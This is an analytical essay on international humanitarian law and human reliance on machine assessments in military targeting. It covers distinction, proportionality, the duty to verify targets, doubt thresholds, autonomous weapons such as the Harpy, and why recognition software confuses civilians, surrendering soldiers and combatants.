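# Human reliance on machine assessments of combatant status and proportionality in targeting

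## What does it mean to rely on a machine's assessment of a target?

Armed forces use software to find possible targets and forecast the harm a strike would do to civilians. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that one such system helped sustain the high tempo of targeting in the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. Many of these tools inform a decision that a person makes. Some weapons select and strike targets themselves once someone has switched them on. In both cases people rely on the machine, meaning that they act on its output without independently establishing that it is correct.

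In a hypothetical case, a program marks a man in a two-storey house as a fighter for an armed group and predicts that bombing the house will kill two civilians. The officer who must approve or refuse the strike can see a roof and a parked car on a drone's video feed, and expects the man to leave within twenty minutes.

The officer has to consider the program's assessments of who the man is and what the bomb will do. A different legal rule governs mistakes in each. If the man is a baker, the strike is unlawful no matter how few bystanders it would kill. If he is a fighter, the strike may still be unlawful, because a family of seven is asleep on the ground floor and the program counted only two people.

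### Distinction and proportionality

Both rules belong to international humanitarian law, the body of treaty and custom that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. The main treaty on attacks is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which some states have never joined. Custom, meaning practice that states accept as binding, fills much of the gap. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* records the findings of a large study of that custom by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It lists both rules as binding in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups.

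The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Proportionality therefore allows some attacks that kill civilians, and it sets no fixed ratio. In the report of an expert meeting, the ICRC accepts that incidental civilian harm may be lawful, but only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it and did not expect it to be excessive. Those precautions include verifying the target as far as feasible.

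The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgement to the time of the decision, which matters when an officer relies on a forecast. Gillard (2018), in a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, divides the civilian side of the assessment into whether the attack will cause the harm and whether the attacker could have expected it. If the officer reasonably expected two deaths and nine people died, the higher toll does not by itself prove a violation. Equally, an attacker who decided recklessly is not excused because the attack happened to cause little harm.

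Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage is harder. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* ranks this among the most difficult rules of international humanitarian law to apply, because it requires balancing two factors that have little to do with each other. There is no common measure for comparing a neighbour's life with an armed group's loss of a commander.

### Who may be attacked

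The word "fighter" on the officer's screen could refer to several legal categories. Soldiers in a state's regular forces, except medical and religious personnel, may be attacked because of their membership, whatever they are doing. According to the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a guide to interpreting this part of the law, they may no longer be attacked on that basis once they leave active duty and return to civilian life. Domestic law generally determines who belongs to these forces, and uniforms and insignia identify them.

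Insurgent groups seldom have a clear marker of membership, so the ICRC looks at what people do. It holds that the armed forces of a non-state party consist only of people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. According to the ICRC's online casebook, that role can be to prepare, carry out or command operations. On this reading, someone who only keeps the group's accounts would remain a civilian, even if he phones the same people as its commanders do.

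Civilians lose their protection only while they participate directly in hostilities, and the ICRC sets three conditions that an act must meet together to count:

- it must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects;
- the harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part;
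- the purpose of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

A specific act of this kind includes preparing for it and travelling there and back. Suppose a farmer lays a roadside bomb on Monday night for a group in which he has no lasting role. He is a lawful target until he has returned from laying it. By Tuesday morning, when he is working in his field, he is no longer a lawful target, though a state may still prosecute him.

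These lines are open to dispute. In the version of *Interpretive Guidance* (2008) printed in its journal, the ICRC presents its recommendations as an institutional position on how to read existing law and disclaims any attempt to change it. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts that position with the US Department of Defense's approach in its Law of War Manual. Two armies could therefore reach different conclusions about the farmer from the same evidence, so a label that a developer built around one army's criteria may not address the question another army has to answer.

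A person stops being a target when he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, whatever made him a target before. Under the Protocol, this covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The prohibition on attacking him applies if the attacker recognises his condition or, in the circumstances, should recognise it. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

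A person's status can depend on membership, a role, a passing act or a physical condition, and some of these can change within minutes. A correct output can therefore become wrong without any fault in the software.

Classification also affects the forecast of civilian deaths. The ICRC notes that an attacker assessing the proportionality of a strike on a military objective need not count nearby civilians who are participating directly in hostilities. Suppose one of the two civilians in the invented case is the man's brother, and the program wrongly marks him as a fighter too. The predicted civilian toll would drop from two to one, although the strike would kill the same people.

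### From detection to strike

The officer's decision comes late in a long process. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published military doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. First, commanders set the goals. Second, staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose a means of attack. Third, units carry out the mission, which includes finding the listed person or object again before striking. Finally, analysts assess what the attack achieved. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back.

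Machine outputs contribute least to setting goals. Blanchard and Bruun think real support from AI at this stage is still more an aspiration than a fact, although wargaming software may have some indirect influence. Machine outputs can contribute much more to making target lists. Software may nominate a man because data on his daily movements correlate with data on people already under suspicion, and may then rank him against other candidates. It may also suggest a munition, or map the surrounding infrastructure for a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian harm a strike will cause. During the mission it can track him, or alert an operator when his phone reaches a certain place. After the strike it can help assess the damage.

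Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute these tools' reputation as mere aids to a human who remains in charge. They argue from reported Israeli practice that such tools have moved into the core functions of identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates how outputs build on one another by following a fictional strike from the first sensor reading onwards. It is a critic's illustration and not evidence about any actual attack. A phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a message, which software intercepts and translates. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The translated words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man.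 An algorithm has rated the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten, just enough for the system to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone, whose object-recognition software picks out crates and "military-aged males".

People can rely on a machine without ever seeing its output. The commander in this story receives an intelligence report approved by an analyst who had no means of checking the translation and no time to check the score. A later approval adds no independent evidence, though the commander may feel that he is relying on a colleague.

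Users also rely on a system's omissions. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a tool for ranking targets influences which possible targets its user sees at all. A system can also leave out bystanders. If its sensors miss a family on the ground floor of a building, nothing on the officer's screen will prompt a question about them.

### Relying before the target is known

All of this concerns decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a human then makes. A wrong output from such a system does harm only if somebody accepts it and acts on it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* defines an autonomous weapon system, by contrast, as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will strike that civilian unless something stops it.

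People who use autonomous weapons also rely on the weapons' assessments, but they do so before those assessments are made. The user activates the weapon with a target profile, which is the set of measurable features that the system treats as marking a target, and perhaps with limits on the area and hours of operation. At that point, the user does not have a particular person or place in view. The user relies instead on the generalisation that anything matching the profile at that place and time will be a lawful target, and that attacking it will not cause excessive incidental harm.

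Blanchard and Bruun point out that users of autonomous weapons therefore make their legal assessments before activation, and that these assessments may no longer hold at the moment of attack. A street that was empty when the operator launched the weapon may be full of people an hour later. The officer with the decision-support system has the easier task of judging one output about one house, and can in principle wait, look again or refuse.

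The boundary between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon depends on how people use the system as well as on how engineers built it. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Changing the setting moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Blanchard and Bruun add that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. In such a case, the effective choice has passed to the people who fielded the system and set its thresholds.

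### Facts, estimates and legal conclusions

To rely on a machine's assessment is to act on it, which a person can do without trusting it. An officer who doubts the program but approves the strike because time is short has relied on it. An officer who trusts it completely but also has a separate, sound report that the man fired a mortar that morning has relied on it much less. Reliance is not wrong in itself. Blanchard and Bruun describe equally broad recognition that humanitarian law lets people use automated tools when making the judgements it requires of them, and that this permission has limits.

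People can rely on a machine's assessment too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice even though the machine is the more reliable guide. Some definitions of automation bias leave out accuracy. One that Blanchard and Bruun quote refers to people who trust automated outputs above their own critical deliberation. That seems too broad, since the machine may deserve more trust on some narrow tasks. If the definition includes accuracy, how often people approve or overrule the machine's advice does not by itself show whether they are biased or using good judgement.

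The kind of assessment the officer relies on matters as much as the degree of reliance. The presence of a certain phone in the house at ten past two is a factual claim that another sensor or a human source might confirm or refute. The figure of two civilian deaths is an estimate based on assumptions about the bomb, the building and who is at home at that hour. A single strike can hardly show whether the method behind the estimate is sound, because even a good method will sometimes be wrong. The judgments that the man is a lawful target and that two deaths would not be excessive are legal conclusions. They require facts and estimates, but someone must also apply a legal category or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which no sensor can do. Blanchard and Bruun report that humans remain responsible for such determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

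Software can blur the differences between an estimate, a fact and permission to attack by presenting them together on one screen. In the Airwars story, the score of seven is an estimate of how likely it is that a person belongs to the enemy army. Somebody decided in advance that seven was enough, so the display showed the person as a member. That looked like a fact, and the analyst treated it as permission to attack.

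## What must a human verify before acting on a machine's identification?

Before an attack based on a score like the one in the Airwars story, Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges the people who plan or approve it to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Lawyers call this the duty of target verification, and it is also a rule of customary law.

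Attackers must check that their targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. They must also check that the targets don't have special protection, as hospitals do, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits the attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and warships generally qualify by their nature. A hotel may qualify by its use while troops are staying there and stop qualifying when they leave.

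The article does not mention civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, whom an attacker may lawfully target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a University of Exeter working paper, recommends applying the article in two steps. The attacker first establishes that the person or object is a lawful target, and then that no rule prohibits attacking it.

### One target, until the strike

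The duty to verify applies to the particular person or object that the attacker is going to hit. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still verify that the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Sari finds the same requirement in the case law. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried a commander, Pavle Strugar, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence on specific targets and found none. An unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges refused to infer the status of the people attacked in each incident from the character of the whole zone.

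Machine outputs often start from a generalisation about how fighters behave. If a program marks a man because his movements resemble those of known fighters, the resemblance is some evidence that he is a fighter, but the officer still has to establish whether he is one.

The duty to verify concerns what the attacker does, not whether the identification proves correct. During the negotiations in the 1970s, states considered a text under which attackers "shall ensure" that their objectives were military. The United Kingdom objected that this implied an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and the conference settled on a standard of feasibility. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The military considerations include the danger to troops sent to check the target and the competing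 demands on surveillance aircraft. An officer who did everything feasible but still struck a civilian has not breached this particular duty. He may have breached it if he relied on the screen alone while a second drone was available, even if the man he struck was a fighter.

Switzerland and Austria thought at the time that only senior commanders could realistically bear these obligations. Sari reports that states have taken the opposite approach in practice. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack, and an officer who can approve or refuse a strike has that discretion.

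Verification must also continue until the attack begins. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting someone on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify. An officer who finds a person's name on last week's list therefore also needs current intelligence.

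### How much doubt is too much

If the evidence leaves a person's status in doubt, Article 50(1) requires that the person be considered a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, but not for military objects such as tanks. If a report suggested that the armed group was using the house as a command post, the officer would have to presume that it was an ordinary home until better evidence removed the doubt.

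Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC told planners to call for more information even if they had "only slight doubt". Many lawyers reject this threshold as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Read literally, though, the instruction requires planners to look again but does not specify how much doubt obliges them to refuse to attack.

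States have adopted less demanding formulas, which Sari collects from their military manuals. The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway permits an attack if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and French doctrine applies that test during target analysis and again before any engagement. The United States requires an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith, and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Under its manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

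These formulas are hard to rank because they measure different things. Norway's is a probability that converts directly into a number, anything above 50 per cent. The British formula describes the doubt that remains, while the French and Spanish one describes the confidence an attacker must have. The American formula concerns whether the belief is sincere and has some basis in evidence.

Suppose that seven in ten people with the score in the Airwars story belonged to the enemy army, and that the analyst had no other information. The score would pass Norway's test. Under the British test, someone would have to decide whether a 30% chance of error amounts to substantial doubt. The same odds seem unlikely to count as reasonable certainty. An American officer who sincerely believed that the man was a soldier would still have to show that the score was more than speculation.

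National formulas are also weak evidence of what international law requires, since an army may choose a stricter standard as a matter of policy. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities, but gave no figure. Expert manuals set no fixed threshold either. Under one of them, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hold back. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed level, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk of misidentification.

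Developers of software that labels people as targets must set a numerical cut-off for applying that label, but the law does not specify one. Two armies that buy the same program may need different cut-offs.

### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify into information gathering, reliability assessment, legal characterisation and individuation, by which he means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one the earlier work concerned. The treaty article expressly mentions only legal characterisation. He derives the other three from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the rules on doubt and the drafting history.

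Machines are most useful for gathering information. Project Maven, an American programme, detects, classifies and tracks objects in drone video and satellite imagery faster than any team of analysts could. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references data to check, for example, that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address. A person still has to check what information is missing. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it recorded its understanding that attackers decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them. A program uses only the feeds connected to it. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. If three alerts about a man all derive from one phone, the officer has only one source, and he needs a way to find that out.

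To assess reliability, a program can calculate how closely a signal or an image matches a stored example and withhold an alert if the match is poor. It can also compare one data source with another. Judging whether to believe a source is harder to automate because it usually depends on qualitative considerations that are difficult to write as rules. For example, an informant may have a grudge, or an enemy may plant false signals. The American manual lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information first among its feasible precautions, and a high match score cannot replace that review. If the translation of "launching soon" in the Airwars story was wrong, a strong match later in the process would not have exposed the error.

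Legal characterisation means deciding whether the facts make someone or something a lawful target. In NATO's planned targeting, staff consult legal advisers while they build the file on a target, and the target's lawfulness is then decided in a formal validation review. Software can report that a vehicle fits the profile of a self-propelled gun, but people have to decide whether such guns are lawful targets and whether the features in the profile are a fair test for them.

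For individuals, the legal category is much harder to express in measurable features. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and may be attacked while he does so. He keeps his protection if he does it for personal gain, even though a camera could record identical footage in both cases.

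The last part, individuation, corresponds to what NATO calls positive identification. Shortly before the strike, the unit confirms with reasonable certainty that a specific entity at a specific place is a valid target. This matters because the validation review was of a file, perhaps weeks earlier, and the weapon will hit whoever is there now. Machines can help a great deal by tracking someone continuously. The Norwegian manual requires a fresh identification if the attacker loses sight of the person, so the officer would have to start this part again after a break in the video feed.

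Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who points out that a unit may formally establish positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the target is lawful. For example, a signal may place a listed phone in the house without showing who is carrying it or whether its owner has left the group.

In planned operations, different teams usually handle these parts over time. When a target appears during an operation, a single cell may have to handle all of them in quick succession. The cell can then easily use one output in place of several checks, as happened with the score in the Airwars story.

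### Two weapons compared

With a decision-support system, a person can still complete all four parts for a known target. An autonomous weapon changes the division of labour between person and machine, which Sari illustrates by comparing two configurations based on real Israeli products. Both are ideal types, and he relies largely on the manufacturers' descriptions, so the comparison is not evidence of how well either weapon performs.

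The first is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries designed to destroy air-defence radars. Its users choose an area and can launch it without knowing where any radar is. The weapon flies to the area, circles while it searches for radar signals, and compares any it detects with a stored library of hostile systems. If a signal matches, the weapon dives onto the radar, but it aborts the attack if the radar switches off before impact.

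The operator completes the legal characterisation before launch. People decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, build the library that represents them and set how certain a match must be. The weapon then gathers some of the information, assesses it by matching the signal against the library and selects the individual emitter.

The Harpy's share of the decision is fairly small for two reasons. It recognises its target by the hostile radar emission that defines the target category, so a match applies the operator's legal decision almost directly. It also strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match, so it does not have to keep track of one object among others for long.

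The other configuration uses technology from the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael. The bomb uses deep learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, to match its camera images against learned characteristics of a target type. Normally, an operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a bolder use, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown. It classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates if there are several, distributes its attack among them and tracks each chosen object until the strike.

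Humans again settle the categories, the profiles, the required certainty and the criteria for ranking. More of the duty nevertheless passes to the machine, mainly because it recognises objects by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the facts that matter in law. A burnt-out howitzer keeps much of the shape of a working one, though destroying it again may offer no military advantage. A wrecked radar, by contrast, emits nothing for a Harpy to match. With the visual system, somebody has to establish how often the proxy and the legal category differ, and the operator's decision that artillery is a lawful target does not establish this.

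The machine also takes on more of the identification between detection and impact, because the weapon must check that it is still following the same object. Sari is concerned that a system that learns could adjust its own target profiles or threshold of certainty, which would come close to redefining the legal category that humans had approved.

Neither configuration is meant for use against people. Learned features would be much weaker evidence of a person's legal status, because no shape or movement shows that someone has a continuous combat function in the way that a radar emission shows the presence of a radar.

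### Whether a machine may make the legal assessment

The division of labour in these examples is controversial. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks", but says humans must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Humans must also judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

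The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as weapons that operate without human intervention after activation, so in its view people can make their legal assessments only beforehand. It therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation. At that moment, the user must ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

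The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints. It proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

Sari objects that a user cannot classify a target before the weapon finds it. If the duty to verify applies to the specific object, and the weapon finds that object an hour after launch, the user cannot have completed verification at launch. He draws the same conclusion about proportionality, since assessing it requires a known target. He also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, because a machine that matches sensor data to a profile at a prescribed level of confidence is already doing part of what Article 57 requires.

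He concludes that the ICRC must either accept that no autonomous weapon could be lawful or give up the claim that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. The first conclusion follows if humans must make every legal assessment and cannot make this one before activation. Some scholars accept it, but neither the ICRC nor most states do.

A defender of the ICRC could reply that a user can verify targets without singling them out. Suppose a navy activates a weapon for one hour over a stretch of open sea, with good evidence that enemy warships are the only objects there that could trigger it. The navy does not know which ship the weapon will hit, but it has grounds to believe that each one is a lawful target. That seems close enough to verification. The reply weakens as the area, the duration and the variety of objects increase. It has little force where people are the targets,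 because a soldier may surrender at any moment after activation. The ICRC's account of verification therefore depends heavily on the restrictions it proposes, and in a busy city that account would fail for the reason Sari gives.

Sari's position leaves humans much to judge before activation. He reads Article 57 as imposing duties on people without specifying the instruments they may use. He treats the rules on doubt in the same way, arguing that a system that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. He says that whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is a question about the adequacy of the system. A human has to answer it in advance, from test results and knowledge of the setting. This is very close to the judgement about the machine's processes that the ICRC reserves for humans. The remaining disagreement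 is over whether the machine may apply the legal category to the particular object once someone has made that judgement well.

Sari argues that the duty requires people to take part if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But he would allow a machine to perform all four parts if human involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage practically disappeared. The system would still have to be able to verify targets above the threshold of doubt, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

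The exception for speed is the weakest part of his argument, because an army can create the urgency itself by organising its operations around fast machines. The ICRC takes the better position that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. If a slower weapon would have let someone intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the slower weapon. The same reasoning seems to apply to decision-support systems. If an army gives its analysts three minutes for a review, that does not show that a longer review was infeasible.

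Both sides accept that obligations continue after a weapon is activated. The ICRC states that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that users must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off in time. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that legal assessments can only come before activation, unless the supervisor's role is to correct an assessment already made.

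### How much reliance states accept

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes three views among states and experts on who may carry out the targeting rules. Some hold that only humans can, because the law assigns the deliberation to them. Others care chiefly about avoiding unlawful effects, and would let machine processes exercise some of the necessary agency if the technology were good enough. A middle view is that humans alone are responsible but may rely on technical systems, and perhaps ought to, when doing so makes unlawful harm less likely.

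Two years later, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on state submissions and on a workshop of 27 legal experts. They found the same broad agreement that Blanchard and Bruun later described: people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and implement aspects of the judgements the law requires, but only within limits. Participants gave four reasons for the limits:

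- some rules address humans expressly, as Article 57 does;
- nobody can transfer accountability to a machine;
- some rules demand judgements about context that technical indicators cannot capture;
- unlimited reliance would contravene the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

These reasons do not all support the same limit. A commander can remain accountable for a strike even if a machine identified the target, so accountability alone does not show that a human must identify it. The argument about context is stronger for a person who may be surrendering than for a warship, and better technology might weaken it. Bruun and colleagues report that some participants regarded the present limits as technical, not legal. They ask states to specify which kind of limit they mean. The meaning of the Martens Clause in this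 setting is also disputed.

The workshop paid particular attention to the rule on doubt. Most or all participants thought that engineers might be able to write doubt into a weapon's code, but that such code should be an additional fail-safe, not a replacement for human evaluation. Sari is less strict and thinks a system can satisfy the rule if it holds fire below a suitable threshold. The United States and the United Kingdom think the targeting rules do not prohibit a high degree of reliance on machines, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. They also accept that people may exercise their judgement well before the weapon engages a target, if the technology and the circumstances allow.

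United Nations negotiators have not resolved the matter. A draft of 5 June 2026, from the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons, calls for human judgement and control but not for constant, direct control. It also refers to "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this phrase could mean that a human must make every legal assessment personally, or only that a human must be accountable for it.

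For those who use autonomous weapons now, the SIPRI workshop produced a more practical list. According to Bruun and colleagues, participants thought that a user should know:

- which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation;
- what will influence whether and when it strikes;
- which features of the environment could affect how it functions;
- how and when the user can intervene;
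- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful;
- the risk that the weapon will malfunction or misidentify a target.

Several participants thought that requiring deep knowledge of the programming was neither legally nor practically feasible. A commander could learn the risk of misidentification without reading code, as long as someone had measured that risk under conditions like those of the attack.

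## How well can machines recognise who may be attacked?

Recognising a target involves several tasks, and machines do some of them far better than others. Image-analysis software may find a truck in a drone video but be unable to tell what it is carrying. It may correctly identify a rifle even though nothing in the picture shows whether the man holding it is a fighter. The error rate for one task is therefore a poor guide to how well the software performs the others.

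### From an image to a legal status

In detection, the program draws a box around a part of the image that probably contains an object of interest, such as a person or a vehicle. In classification, it assigns the object to a category, such as "truck" or "tank". Many current programs use deep learning to do both at once. Each result has a confidence score, and users normally see the result only if its score passes a set threshold.

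Tracking links these results over time, so the system treats the man leaving a house at noon as the man who entered it at eleven. Some systems follow people from camera to camera by face, gait or movement. Airwars warns that these systems may wrongly mark people as combatants for resembling known targets or taking similar routes. If the system switches to the wrong man partway through, it applies the first man's correct identification to someone else.

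The last step is to infer a legal status. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller break this step down using the example of a parked civilian truck full of building supplies. To spare it, an attacker has to recognise in turn that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. The first three judgements depend mostly on appearance, but the fourth may depend on what is under a tarpaulin.

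Their other example is a group of women cutting grass with sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The attacker must recognise that the women are wearing ordinary clothes without any distinctive sign of an armed group, cutting grass rather than digging positions, and holding tools rather than rifles.

No sensor measures membership of an armed group or the purpose of an act, so any machine assessment of a person's status has to rely on proxies, meaning measurable features that tend to accompany that status.

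### How the proxies fail

In a war between states, a uniform is the best proxy for who may be attacked, because regular soldiers are lawful targets by virtue of belonging to the armed forces. But an army medic, whom the law protects, may wear the same uniform as a rifleman.

A weapon is weaker evidence. A shopkeeper who carries a rifle to keep looters away looks much like a fighter on guard duty.

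Location is even weaker evidence. In the Airwars story, cameras had recorded the suspect near a major enemy base three times in recent weeks, and this counted towards his score. The cameras would have recorded the same pattern for a bus driver whose route passed the base.

The suspect's phone had also made six calls to members of the enemy army. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) points out that a system may treat any link to a combatant as significant, however remote. Two people might be connected only because they went to the same school.

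Developers can combine proxies, but this helps much less if the proxies tend to be wrong about the same people. Someone who grew up beside an army base will probably pass it often, phone neighbours who serve there and have them as friends on social media. His location, calls and online contacts would all suggest that he is a combatant, for the same innocent reason. A program that counted them as three independent pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the probability that he is one.

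### Objects that are military by nature

Some objects can be identified with much less inference. An air-defence radar emits the signal that defines its category, and the Harpy homes in on that signal. A tank is also fairly easy to identify, since few civilian objects look like one and it has no ordinary civilian use. Trabucco and Heller discuss a proposal that an autonomous weapon which cannot otherwise comply with the rule of distinction should select only targets whose status is beyond question. They concede that this might make the weapon less effective.

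Even an object shaped like a tank may not be a worthwhile target. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, through a series of exercises that began in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test that summer in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, an exercise late that year used an inflatable tank in the open. Both times the program found what its users were looking for, but in a real battle a rocket fired at either object would probably have been wasted.

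### Surrender, wounds and armed civilians

The hardest cases are people whose appearance suggests that they are targets although the law protects them.

Experts disagree about whether machines can recognise surrender. The scholars Steven Umbrello and Nathan Gabriel Wood hold that machines cannot reliably tell when a combatant is out of the fight. Trabucco and Heller reply that recognising surrender takes no sensitivity to context, because the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender. In their view, a machine would only have to recognise acts such as raising a white flag or putting up one's hands. They expect machines to be well able to do this eventually, if they can't already, but they cite no test of it.

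The optimistic view is plausible for a man standing in the open, close to a good camera. But his raised arms might cover only a few pixels in an image from a high-flying drone, or he might be inside a vehicle or behind a wall. The rule protects a person whose surrender the attacker should have recognised in the circumstances, so an army could hardly use its choice of a sensor too coarse to show the surrender as an excuse.

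A wounded soldier may make no gesture. If he is unconscious, he still has his uniform and perhaps his weapon, so he can look like a sniper lying still in hiding. The nearest comparable research is on civilian rescue. The dataset in *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023) labels people filmed by drones as safe, evacuating, calling for help or in an emergency. Extras played students, office workers, firefighters and other characters, none of them soldiers. A program might learn to recognise these performances but not a real casualty in body armour.

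*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes software to recognise people whom the law protects on the battlefield, and suggests researchers could build a training dataset from internet videos. The program would recognise combatants and exclude everyone else. That default suits the presumption of civilian status, but it would not protect a wounded soldier unless the program could also recognise that he was wounded. The paper reports no measured results for this task.

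Sensors can detect a civilian's weapon but not the reason for carrying it. Marco Sassòli, a lawyer whom Trabucco and Heller count among the optimists, accepts that it may be especially difficult to automate the signs people use to judge whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who is more pessimistic, has argued that sensors may show that something is human but not much else, and that the law contains no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code.

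Trabucco and Heller rightly reply that insurgents have posed as civilians for centuries and have fooled human soldiers too, but this does not show that a machine would do better.

### Where the errors come from

Many errors arise because the training data does not represent the people or places a system will encounter. *Eye in the Sky* (2018) describes a dataset for recognising violent individuals from the air. Its 2,000 images, taken by a small drone at heights of two to eight metres, show 25 people aged 18 to 25 acting out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling. None of the images show elderly people or were taken from the heights at which military drones usually operate. Viveros Álvarez warns that a lack of diversity in the data can lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. She also fears that a system might generalise falsely, for example by marking all ambulances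 as military objectives after fighters misuse one.

Recognition models can fail when the setting changes. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. New training data can help, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

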